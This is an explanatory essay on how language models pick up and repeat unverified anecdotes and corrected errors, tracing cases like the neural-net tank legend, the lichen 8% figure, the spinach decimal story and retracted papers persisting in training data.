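# How language models absorb and repeat unverified anecdotes from self-published text

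## What counts as an unverified anecdote, and how a language model comes to repeat one

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text and then writes new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them factual questions. Some of the answers contain stories that nobody has traced to a witness, a document or an experiment. People repeated such stories in textbooks, speeches, press releases and blogs long before chatbots existed. A language model can pick them up from that text and repeat them in the same tone it uses for well-documented facts.

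### Stories, claims and the places they appear

An unverified anecdote is a story about a particular person, event or result that may be true but that nobody can trace to a first-hand record. According to a famous example from artificial intelligence, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to pick out photographs with tanks in them. The network seemed to work until somebody noticed that the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny ones, which meant it had learned to detect the weather.

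*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on its author's personal website, collects versions of this story going back to 1992. In some versions the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, and in another it separates real tanks from plywood cutouts. The giveaway also varies between the clouds, the angle of the shadows and the way someone developed the film. The essay's author and several others spent more than five years looking for a primary source and found only secondary sources citing each other. In a similar search, in the discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, readers of the forum LessWrong traced the story back to a 1992 text that introduces it as a "legend" and a 1998 web page with the warning that it "might be apocryphal".

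An apocryphal claim is one that is widely repeated but false or without any known basis, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. An unverified story is one that hasn't been confirmed, and it may come to be called apocryphal after people investigate it. This may have happened to the tank story. The essay's author concludes that the usual version never happened, and that it probably grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s.

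Self-published text is text that its author or owner releases without independent editorial or peer review. Examples include hobbyists' blogs, company web pages, self-printed memoirs and preprints (papers that researchers post before any journal has checked them). Promotional text is written to sell or advance a product, person or organisation, as in a razor advertisement. A press release is both self-published and promotional, while a paid newspaper article may be only promotional. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering the behaviour of language models, mentions that models asked which company makes the "objectively best" razor often answer Gillette. The paper attributes this to advertising slogans in the training data, which is plausible, but it presents this as a likely explanation, not a traced one.

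Self-published text is not unreliable as a class. The usual ranking of sources fails for the tank story, because someone writing on a personal website checked it while edited publications repeated it. Linda Null and Julie Lobur, in an edited computer science textbook that has gone through several editions, present the experiment as something the US military actually did. *The New York Times* printed it in 2017 as a "classic parable" from an MIT professor, without suggesting that it might not have happened.

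Sometimes the unreviewed source is also the only first-hand one. In a video posted on YouTube in 2011, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described a friend's machine that could tell Bach chorales from students' exercises. Minsky had looked through the scores himself and found that the machine could have told them apart by the notes in one corner of the page, though he hesitates over which corner it was. He then told the tank story, set at "one of our research institutions", but gave no sign of having been there. The recording therefore contains both a first-hand account and an unverified anecdote, and a reader has to ask how Minsky knew each story to tell which is which.

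A first-hand record lets readers see when a story has changed in retelling. The tank essay also traces a newer story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow. In 2017 a blogger presented it as a case of a machine accidentally learning the wrong lesson. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explain that they trained the bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Anyone can quickly correct the blogger's version by checking the paper, but the tank story has no known first-hand record to check.

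### Training a model and using it

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in this corpus. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining doesn't check whether the text is true. If the tank story occurs often in the corpus, learning to continue it correctly makes the model better at the prediction task.

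Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as examples of good answers, or by rewarding it for responses that human raters prefer. The psychologist Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than putting a removable filter on top of them.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, though a company may save their conversations and train on them later. The input changes with each question and includes the user's words, the conversation so far and any documents the product adds. With live search, the system looks for web pages while it is answering and copies text from them into the input before the model writes its answer. ChatGPT is a system of this kind, a product that combines one or more models with web access.

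### Two routes into an answer

An anecdote can reach an answer in two ways. The model may have stored it in its weights during training. Or the model may read it on a page while answering, in which case a single page can be enough for the model to repeat it. According to Lin, user studies find that people confuse generating text with searching for it. A chatbot's interface does little to clear up the confusion, because both routes produce the same kind of fluent paragraph.

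The simplest way to tell whether a story comes from a model's weights or from a page it was given is to remove the page. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this systematically in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They picked out names from Wikipedia passages and prompted each model for them in three formats without showing it the passage. They counted a name as known if any attempt produced it. Their three models, all fairly small, produced roughly half of the names. A user can do a crude version of this test by switching off search, opening a new conversation and asking again. If the model repeats the story, its weights can supply it. Otherwise the story probably came from the page, although one failed attempt is weak evidence because recall varies with the wording of the question.

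The test is least informative for well-known stories. If a page in the search results was also in the training data, the model could have produced the same words without reading it, and no one can tell from the output whether it used the page. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gave this problem its name. The problem is likely to affect famous anecdotes, which have many copies in the training corpus and several more among the search results.

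Researchers with access to a model's internal states can do somewhat better. Brink and colleagues trained a small classifier on those states, and it identified the source of an answer with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but they had built their examples so that only one source was available. Yu and colleagues worked on the harder case, comparing a model's internal states with and without a document. Across nine model variants, they could distinguish documents from the training period from later ones with an average score of 0.84, against 0.57 for the best measures based on the text alone (0.5 is chance). They note that this detects earlier exposure to a document and does not establish which source a given answer used. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that, where the supplied text overlaps with what the weights already hold, every attribution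 method tested did close to chance at separating the sources.

Asking a model where its answer came from may not reveal the true source. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Deleting or replacing the document after the answer, but before the question about its source, never changed the reply. In the runs that met their conditions, transplanting the stored internal state of the question and answer from a run with a different document always changed it. The reply therefore depends on a trace left over from answering, and the model does not recheck the document. It remains unclear whether the trace records that a document was *available* or that the model *used* it. A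 model shown the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" names the document as its source, though it answers "Paris" just as readily when the document is about snow.

These experiments all used plain facts or encyclopaedia passages. It seems reasonable to assume that the same basic difficulty applies to anecdotes, but not that the scores would be the same.

Confusing the routes leads people to fix the wrong thing. Correcting a web page doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained, and retraining won't fix an error that the system reads from a live page each time someone asks.

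Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself and was told that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement from noyb, the European data-protection group that took up his case. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that the answer placed the boys' deaths in a pond near Trondheim in December 2020. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

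OpenAI later added live search to ChatGPT, and the story stopped appearing. The company told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version without this feature. But search gives the model better text to work from and doesn't change its weights, so the model may still produce the story when search is off or finds nothing useful. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that, in response to an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data.

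noyb's own diagnosis has a gap too. The group worries that the incorrect data may remain in the model's dataset, which assumes that the dataset contained a false statement about Holmen in the first place. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how the story came about. If the model assembled it from fragments about other people, there is no false record to delete.

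### Repeated falsehoods and invented ones

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. Their test has 817 questions that some people get wrong, including the knuckle question. They distinguish imitative falsehoods from errors a model makes because it has failed to learn something. For example, GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643, and it had not learned that wrong number from any web page. A model that fits its training text more closely should make fewer errors like this but *more* imitative ones, so the two need different remedies. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless reply about glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

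That pattern held for the models of 2021. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models approach the human score on a revised version of the test, in which they choose between two answers. But that score overstates their ability. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier that never sees the question and uses only surface features of the answers, chiefly how many negations they contain, and it told true from false 69% of the time. Progress on famous myths also may not extend to obscure anecdotes, because models can learn from the many web pages that debunk the knuckle claim, but no such pages exist for a story that nobody has checked.

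An invention is a false statement that no source contains. In everyday use, "hallucination" covers both inventions and unverified claims repeated from a source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the old myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space beside the statement that Thomas Edison invented the internet. The *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* argues that grouping such mechanisms together is unhelpful, which seems right because they need different remedies. Reducing repetition requires better sources or better judgement about sources, while reducing invention requires a model that stops when it lacks the information to answer.

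The most direct way to distinguish them is to search the training text. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) did this in *HALoGEN* for three to eight of the 14 models they tested, depending on the task. All 14 are now old. They sorted errors by whether the corpus held the correct fact, an incorrect one (or a true one taken out of context), or neither. When models writing code called on software packages that do not exist in the public index, between 38% and 72% of the names occurred in the corpora searched, often as somebody's private file or an outdated package. But when the researchers asked about the "famous meeting" of two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, some models described the meeting even though the two names in such pairs rarely appeared together in any document, which suggests the models invented it. Finding a phrase in a corpus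 does not prove that it caused the error, and for several models the researchers had to guess which corpus to search.

Most users cannot search a training corpus, but they can ask the same question several times. Answers a model invents tend to vary, whereas a misconception learned from text should come out the same each time. The *Nature* paper gives the example of a model that names the target of a cancer drug correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A consistent error is only a hint that the model learned it from text, however. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 extra samples, and found that they do not become rarer as models grow. These errors were mostly specific to one model. Of the questions on which one model was consistently wrong, a second, larger model from another company made the same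 consistent error on only 9.6%. If most of these errors came from widespread folklore, the models would probably share more of them. Agreement between different models is better evidence of a shared written source than one model repeating its own answer, though it does not show whether the source was right.

Some false claims are partly repeated and partly invented. heise online recalls a chatbot that confused a man with the cases he had written about. The details came from existing text, but the accusation against him had no source. An unverified anecdote can also be true. A model that repeats a true but untraceable story has not produced an imitative falsehood, even though the story got into the answer in the same way. Research on misconceptions is therefore a better guide to how models come to repeat anecdotes than to how often those anecdotes are wrong.

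### The path of a claim

A story like the one about the tanks starts among people, who retell it, alter it and drop whatever source it had. Copies end up on web pages and in books, and developers gather some of them into a training corpus. Training stores the story in the model's weights, more firmly in some cases than in others. Then a user asks a question, and the model repeats the story from its weights, from a page that live search has just fetched, or from both. If the user puts the answer on a blog or into a report, it becomes another copy that a search engine can find or a developer can add to a training corpus. A story the model invented can also enter circulation this way, because publishing it gives later readers a source to cite.

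## How copying makes one source look like many

A claim can gain authority without gaining evidence, because everyone who repeats it gives the next person something to cite. This happened regularly before language models existed, and researchers have traced a few such claims almost to their origins.

### From a seminar remark to the textbooks

One such claim is that lichens dominate about 8% of the Earth's land surface. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced it to a 1974 seminar at McMaster University, where Vernon Ahmadjian, a prominent lichen researcher, mentioned the figure to graduate students. Nobody asked where it came from. One of the students, Douglas Larson, repeated it at a conference in 1986 and then in the published proceedings, which were not peer reviewed, writing "roughly 8%" without giving a source. In 1995 Ahmadjian used the figure in a letter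 to *BioScience* and credited it to Larson, apparently without realising that Larson had heard it from him.

Later authors could cite two publications, one by each man, but neither contained a measurement. Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 peer-reviewed papers. At least 12 dropped the hedge and stated it as certain. Seventeen changed the number, with values ranging from 6% to 10%, and at least 18 replaced "dominated" with a different idea, such as cover or diversity. Some authors cited a paper that cited another paper, in chains up to four deep. The figure also appeared in 13 books and other academic documents, including popular textbooks on lichens, and nine of the 13 gave no source.

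Nobody has surveyed the world's lichens, so 8% could still be about right. The account of the seminar depends on Larson's memory half a century later, but he is one of the paper's authors and the story is embarrassing for him, which makes it easier to believe.

Drotos and colleagues suggest that the figure spread because it was plausible, useful and hard to disprove. People would have questioned a claim of 80%, and the 8% figure helped lichen researchers argue that others were neglecting their subject. Plausibility also helped spread a famous quotation in which William H. Stewart, a US Surgeon General, supposedly declared that medicine had conquered infectious disease. According to *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, the quotation began with speakers recalling, at second hand, a speech from more than two decades earlier. Nobody could find the transcript. Someone then published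 the quotation with an incorrect citation, which made it look documented. From the late 1940s into the 1980s, many doctors did believe that infections were beaten, so the quotation sounded like something Stewart would have said.

### A false name that became its own proof

When Ahmadjian cited Larson, a single unsupported remark began to look like the view of two experts. This is circular sourcing, in which a claim seems to be confirmed by several sources that all derive from one origin or from each other. In the closely related Woozle effect, frequent citation makes an unsupported claim look established. The name comes from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, where Pooh and Piglet walk in circles tracking an imaginary animal and grow more worried as their own footprints add to the trail.

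News outlets can repeat a claim from Wikipedia within days and then appear to confirm it. On 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economy minister, an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in his Wikipedia entry. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the tabloid *Bild* printed the extra name on its front page the next day, and that the news site Spiegel Online used it too. The Spiegel Online writer had checked the name only on Wikipedia, although the news agency DPA had sent the correct version.

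Someone removed "Wilhelm" from the Wikipedia entry and asked for proof. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* says the proof offered was a Spiegel Online article that quoted Guttenberg reciting his full name. The quotation may have been genuine, but the article's writer had apparently filled in the name from Wikipedia while the false edit was in place. According to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009), the false name then went back into the entry with a press story as its source.

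Slashdot's account comes from an anonymous reader and Techdirt's is also second-hand, so the two may share a source. The rest of the case is unusually well documented. The prankster described the edit in a guest article for a German media blog, and *Bild* and Spiegel Online published corrections. Wikipedia keeps a dated record of its edits, which most rumours lack. A chatbot's answer can now take the newspaper's place in the same loop.

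### How a research field came to believe a claim

Circular sourcing can also develop slowly, across hundreds of papers whose authors mostly act in good faith. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the spread of a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. According to the claim, patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and the protein injures the fibres.

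Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the English-language papers in PubMed, a medical database, and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. He extracted every statement about the claim and the 675 citations supporting those statements. He separated papers with primary data on whether patients' muscle contained the molecules from reviews, animal experiments and other papers. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

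Four papers that supported the claim received 94% of the network's 214 citations to primary data. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other 6% of citations went to six papers with results that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Nobody published a rebuttal of the six papers.

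Greenberg calls this citation bias, and it doesn't require intent to mislead. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a psychologist recalls leaving a study with contrary results out of talks for a year or two, despite having worked with its authors and knowing their findings well.

The second distortion is amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If a paper cites two reviews that both cite the same experiment, two paths lead to that one experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths. A newcomer following citations from almost any recent paper would have reached the same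 few reviews, and through them the same laboratory.

Greenberg's third category, invention, covers several ways of creating facts through citation. In citation diversion, an author changes the meaning of the cited work. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β-amyloid in three of its five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact. One paper proposed that β-amyloid builds up before other damage appears, and a later paper cited this as established. Of the 37 citations supporting that idea, nine were dead ends, leading to papers that do not discuss the order of events. Some authors also cited brief abstracts as if they were full papers, and others claimed experimental results in the titles of papers that contained no such experiments.

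To test whether neglecting contrary results mattered, Greenberg simulated a citation network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. This is good evidence that selective citation made the field look more united than its data warranted.

Greenberg studied only one claim and ran no experiments to test whether it was true. He also didn't compare its citation network with that of a well-supported claim, so it is hard to know how much imbalance is normal. The study shows that citation can give a claim unfounded authority, but not how often this happens.

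### The decimal point in the spinach

Corrections can spread in the same way as mistakes. According to a popular story, spinach became known as a source of iron because a misplaced decimal point made its iron content look ten times too high. K. Sune Larsson stated this as fact in the *Journal of Internal Medicine* in 1995, citing a 1981 article by Hamblin. Ole Bjørn Rekdal opened the 2014 paper "Academic urban legends" with Larsson's sentence, which first struck Rekdal because it overturned a belief held since childhood (extract in Lusk, *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?*).

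Hamblin's article was no better sourced than the belief. A forum post, *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, quotes Rekdal noting the article's "complete lack of documentation" and explaining that it leaves unclear who made the error and who discovered it. Other authors had nevertheless repeated the story in journals and books. A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, admitted to having been wrong about it too. The story is usually told as a warning about academics who copied a figure without checking it, but the people repeating it had generally not checked the claim about the decimal point.

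Rekdal built on work by Mike Sutton, who had challenged the story in *The Discovery of Braced Myths* (2010), published on a personal blog, The Dysology Hypothesis. Sutton argued, convincingly in Rekdal's view, that the high nineteenth-century figures had another cause, such as contamination during the analysis or confusion between fresh and dried spinach. Drying removes water, so dried leaves contain much more iron than the same weight of fresh ones. Sutton also rejected Hamblin's claim that Popeye's creator had chosen spinach to promote it for its iron.

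*The wrong old narrative* later reported a real decimal error in a 1939 article in *Science*, but that article was about dried peas and beans. The paper proposes that Arnold E. Bender, an eminent researcher, misremembered the article and so started the spinach version in the 1970s. That would explain a lot, but it is a guess about what Bender had in mind fifty years ago, and the 1939 error doesn't confirm it.

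Publishing a better-sourced debunking may not stop a story. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 40 rejected it, and the rest were neutral. Three debunkings are too few to establish a general rate, but the result shows that citing a critical paper doesn't necessarily mean accepting its criticism. Researchers also continue to cite retracted papers.

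### The search for the tank experiment

A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus calls the story of the neural network that learned to detect the weather a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells the story in very similar words but omits the word "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* documents that later writers who give a source at all usually cite something recent, such as Dreyfus, and that the citations lead no further back.

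Some of the versions quoted in the essay also show signs of copying. Linda Null and Julie Lobur's textbook describes 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, with half of each group kept back for testing, and a suspicious Pentagon that asks for more pictures. Neil Fraser's 1998 web page, which has the warning that the textbook lacks, includes all of these details. The two may share an earlier source, but they are unlikely to be separate reports of an event.

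Investigators found a real project, but it matches the legend poorly. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. He did not mention a failure, and neither does the team's 1964 paper. An earlier report from the same research describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, the clue that the network in the story relied on.

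The story probably began with a question from Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where the speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't mention anyone testing the suggestion. The essay's author proposes that listeners retold the objection as if it had been the result, and that later storytellers added the missing details, such as how the Army found out.

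Nobody has found a report, a set of photographs or a named researcher connected with a network that failed in this way. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk considered whether the story began with the final report on a widely reused data set, but that report can't be the source because the Dreyfus article was already in print in 1992. There is no record of the talk Fredkin remembered either. The speaker may have been presenting the Philco-Ford work, but this is an inference from the date and the subject.

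The main reasons to doubt the story are that there is no record of it and that its versions contradict each other. Both are reasonable, but the Army classified the final reports of the one project that resembles the story, so the lack of a public record is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be for a civilian experiment. It seems fair to call the story unverified and probably false.

### What five reports are worth

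Agreement between witnesses is good evidence when each had a separate chance to get the story right. Suppose a reader puts the odds that a story is true at 1 to 20 (about 5%) and then finds five reports of it. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the story is true (say, 30%) as if it is false (10%). By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by three, so five multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. The odds are then 243 to 20, which is a probability of about 92%.

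Now suppose the reader has the same five pages, but four of the writers copied the first. Those four would have published the same thing whether or not the story was true, so their reports leave the odds unchanged. Only the first report counts, and the odds are 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%.

| Independent reports among the five | Odds that the story is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 20 | 13% |
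| 2 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 3 | 27 to 20 | 57% |
| 4 | 81 to 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 243 to 20 | 92% |

Later writers often do a little checking, so their reports depend only partly on the first. Suppose each of the four repeats the first report without checking half the time. The other half of the time, the writer investigates and, as before, publishes the story with a chance of 30% if it is true and 10% if it is false. Each later writer therefore publishes it 65% of the time if it is true and 55% if it is false, so each of their reports multiplies the odds by 65/55, or about 1.18, instead of three. All five reports raise the odds to about 5.9 to 20, a probability of 23%. This is far below the midpoint between 13% and 92% because a reader who can't tell which writers investigated has to discount all four.

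The four supportive papers in Greenberg's network show another kind of partial dependence. They reported actual experiments, so they provided more evidence than copies would. But a flaw in one laboratory's methods could affect all four, and Greenberg points out that the laboratory's reagents could not reliably distinguish β-amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Four papers from four laboratories using different methods would have been much stronger evidence.

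Shared mistakes are one of the better signs of copying. *Overstating the evidence*, a paper on double counting when researchers pool studies, cites an example from the chemist and writer Primo Levi, who became suspicious of a recipe that called for exactly 23 drops of a reagent. He eventually found an old card that said "2 or 3". If two manuals both asked for 23 drops, we could safely assume they had a common source. The mistaken "Wilhelm" in the German newspapers was the same kind of sign. Copying is harder to recognise when a story has no distinctive error, and a reader may be unable to tell whether five reports belong in the top row of the table or the bottom one.

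Finding one first-hand record can be more useful than finding more reports. If the odds that a story is true start at 1 to 20, a document that is 100 times more likely to exist if the story is true than if it is false raises them to 100 to 20, or a probability of about 83%, without counting the retellings.

### Why people cite what they have not checked

Nobody can trace every statement in a textbook or research paper to a first-hand record, so writers have to rely on other people's work. This usually turns out well. Greenberg suggests that many accepted claims in biomedicine spread through information cascades, in which people see an advantage in going along with the prevailing view whatever they know themselves. He adds that many of these claims rest on sound data, but does not estimate how many.

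The accuracy of citations varies a great deal, and even a correct citation establishes only that the earlier author made the claim. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* examined 130 publications that cited 19 papers from one laboratory and judged 88% of the citations correct. Most of the errors were secondary citations, where an author credits a paper for something it took from elsewhere. The same analysis found an error rate of 70% for citations of another paper from that laboratory, and it mentions earlier research that put the rate in medical journals at 25%.

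Copying matters little when a reader already has good reason to believe a claim. If the odds that a routine claim is true are 9 to 1, a single report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises them to 27 to 1, or 96%. Whether four more reports are independent or copied then makes little practical difference. Copying does most harm when a claim is surprising, because the reader needs the extra reports to be real evidence. The anecdotes that people most enjoy repeating are often surprising, so it makes sense to focus limited checking time on them.

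Saying where a figure came from also takes much less work than checking it. Larson couldn't have measured the world's lichens in 1987, but could have credited the figure to Ahmadjian's seminar in one line. Ahmadjian might then have recognised his own number in 1995, and later readers would have known to ask him where he got it.

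## Why retracted and corrected claims stay in circulation

Some false claims get an official correction. A journal can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, and legislators and standards bodies publish corrections to their own texts. These corrections are easier to study than debunkings of anecdotes, and should be easier to spread, because each one has a date, an issuer and an exact target. Yet many readers still rely on the original version, and it remains in many papers, datasets and language models.

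### Readers who remember the correction

People who have read a correction often keep relying on the information it was meant to replace, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the best-known demonstration, from 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a story that led them to believe flammable material in a closet had caused a warehouse fire. A correction then told some of them that the closet had been empty, and everyone answered questions about the story and the cause of the fire. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes this procedure. Readers who had seen the correction still drew on the flammable material in their answers. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, a paper on how to run such experiments, this happened even when people demonstrably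 remembered the correction.

One explanation is that readers build a mental model in which the flammable material caused the event. The correction removes that cause without supplying another, so readers fall back on the only explanation they have. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports evidence for this account from 435 people who read a fictitious news report and its retraction. In another explanation, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes a correction as a "false" tag attached to a claim in memory, and people may later retrieve the claim without the tag.

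Misinformation still influences people after it has been corrected, though the effect is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence of 0.05 on the correlation scale, where zero would mean that corrections worked completely. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original misinformation. They worked worse when the misinformation had a credible source, when people had already seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. By these standards, a retracted paper is hard to correct because it appeared in a journal and other authors may have cited it for years, but the retraction notice usually comes from the same journal, which should help.

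Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, ran two experiments on whether a correction works better when it also explains how the mistake came about. They tested explanations that blamed either deliberate deception or an honest error, and found no evidence that either kind helped. Working out where a legend came from may therefore be good history, but it may not help debunkers persuade more people.

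Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded in a 2023 meta-analysis that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to the way the analysis pooled two different measures. If people rate their belief in a false claim at 2 out of 10 before reading the misinformation, 6 after reading it and 4 after a correction, the correction has lowered belief by two points, and two points of the misinformation's effect remain. Chan and Albarracín counted the remaining effect as negative and averaged it with the correction's effect, so a correction that reversed half the increase in belief would score zero.

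In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended pooling measures of correction and persistence, but also reported the correction effect separately, at 0.39 standard deviations. They pooled the measures because researchers who study correction seem to leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little persisted, so the two biases partly cancel. The bias in correction studies also suggests that 0.39 is somewhat too high. Corrections of scientific claims therefore seem to help modestly and leave some of the false belief in place.

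The two teams also disagreed about how other researchers had read the original paper. Of 52 citing papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing, while Chan and Albarracín counted six.

### Papers that cite withdrawn work

The warehouse readers saw the correction, but researchers who cite a retracted paper may never have seen the notice. Sébastien Gracia's *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) measured how often such citations occur, as part of a larger study of corrections. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, a French company that sells knowledge tools to businesses and developed the study's measurement instrument, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

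Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited a year or more after their retraction. There were 2,210 such citations in total, but one paper received 637 of them, and the median was one per paper. Most retracted papers therefore receive few or no late citations, while a small number continue to be cited heavily.

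How the citing authors used these papers is less certain. Gracia's AI reader could confirm only 24 of 32 sampled citations, short of the standard Gracia had set in advance, mainly because publishers' sites blocked it. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia rightly reports these as individual cases, not as a rate. They fit the account of Schneider, who studies such citations and told The Scientist for *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that researchers constantly cite retracted work.

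OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so anyone who looked them up there would almost always have seen a warning. Authors who cite them may instead be working from a PDF they saved years earlier, or copying a reference from someone else's list without opening the paper.

McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, give two examples of papers that were still cited after they were retracted. A paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink on soy labels and taste has 94 citations, including 19 after its retraction in 2017. A 2015 paper on TIGIT, which regulates immune responses, has 529 citations, including 60 after the journal retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal don't sort the late citations by type, so some may be criticisms.

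### The uncorrected copies in training data

The same gap can arise on a much larger scale when developers collect text for a language model. Gracia searched four public training datasets for errors that an official body had already corrected.

| What Gracia searched for | Dataset | Number searched | Found uncorrected or retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in EU law | EurlexResources, a legal collection | 2,082 | 1,989 (95.5%) |
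| Errors in EU law | FineWeb-2, French and Italian web pages | 1,764 | at least 124 (7.0%) |
| Errors in Internet standards | a sample of FineWeb, English web pages | 2,321 | at least 60 (2.6%) |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a collection of scientific papers | 38,422 | about 12,200 (32%) |

When the EU finds a mistake in a published act, it leaves the original unchanged and issues the right wording in a separate document called a corrigendum. Gracia extracted thousands of corrections that apply to a single language version and searched the acts concerned for the wrong wording. The table includes the 2,082 corrections for which the search could tell the wrong wording from the right one. Nearly all of them were missing from the acts, which is less surprising given that the collection holds acts as first published. Gracia checked 337,204 of the collection's documents and found no corrigenda.

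Many of the errors matter. In a random sample of 100, Gracia classed 46 as changing the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and without it the number falls to 20. For example, the French text of Directive 2002/15/EC originally required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two. The Italian text of another act assigned record-keeping to the Commission instead of the correct authority.

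Few websites quote any given passage of EU law, so most of the 1,764 errors had no chance to appear on the web, and the much lower figures there don't mean that it absorbs corrections better. Of the 124 errors that did appear, 113 were on sites other than the EU's own. The result for Internet standards depends heavily on which date the count starts from. Gracia counted pages that a crawler had collected more than a month after someone *reported* the error. Counting from the last update to the correction notice leaves only two cases out of 60, although a 2019 migration gave many notices a new date. One of the 60 is a rule about how much data a computer may send at the start of a connection, with "larger" printed where "smaller" belongs.

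Gracia matched the titles and years of retracted papers against peS2o, which developers have used as the scientific part of a larger training corpus. Nearly half of the retracted health and biology papers Gracia searched for were in it. From a sample of 145 confirmed matches, Gracia estimates that nothing in the corpus mentions the retraction for 79% of the retracted papers, so a model trained on that corpus alone could not learn of it.

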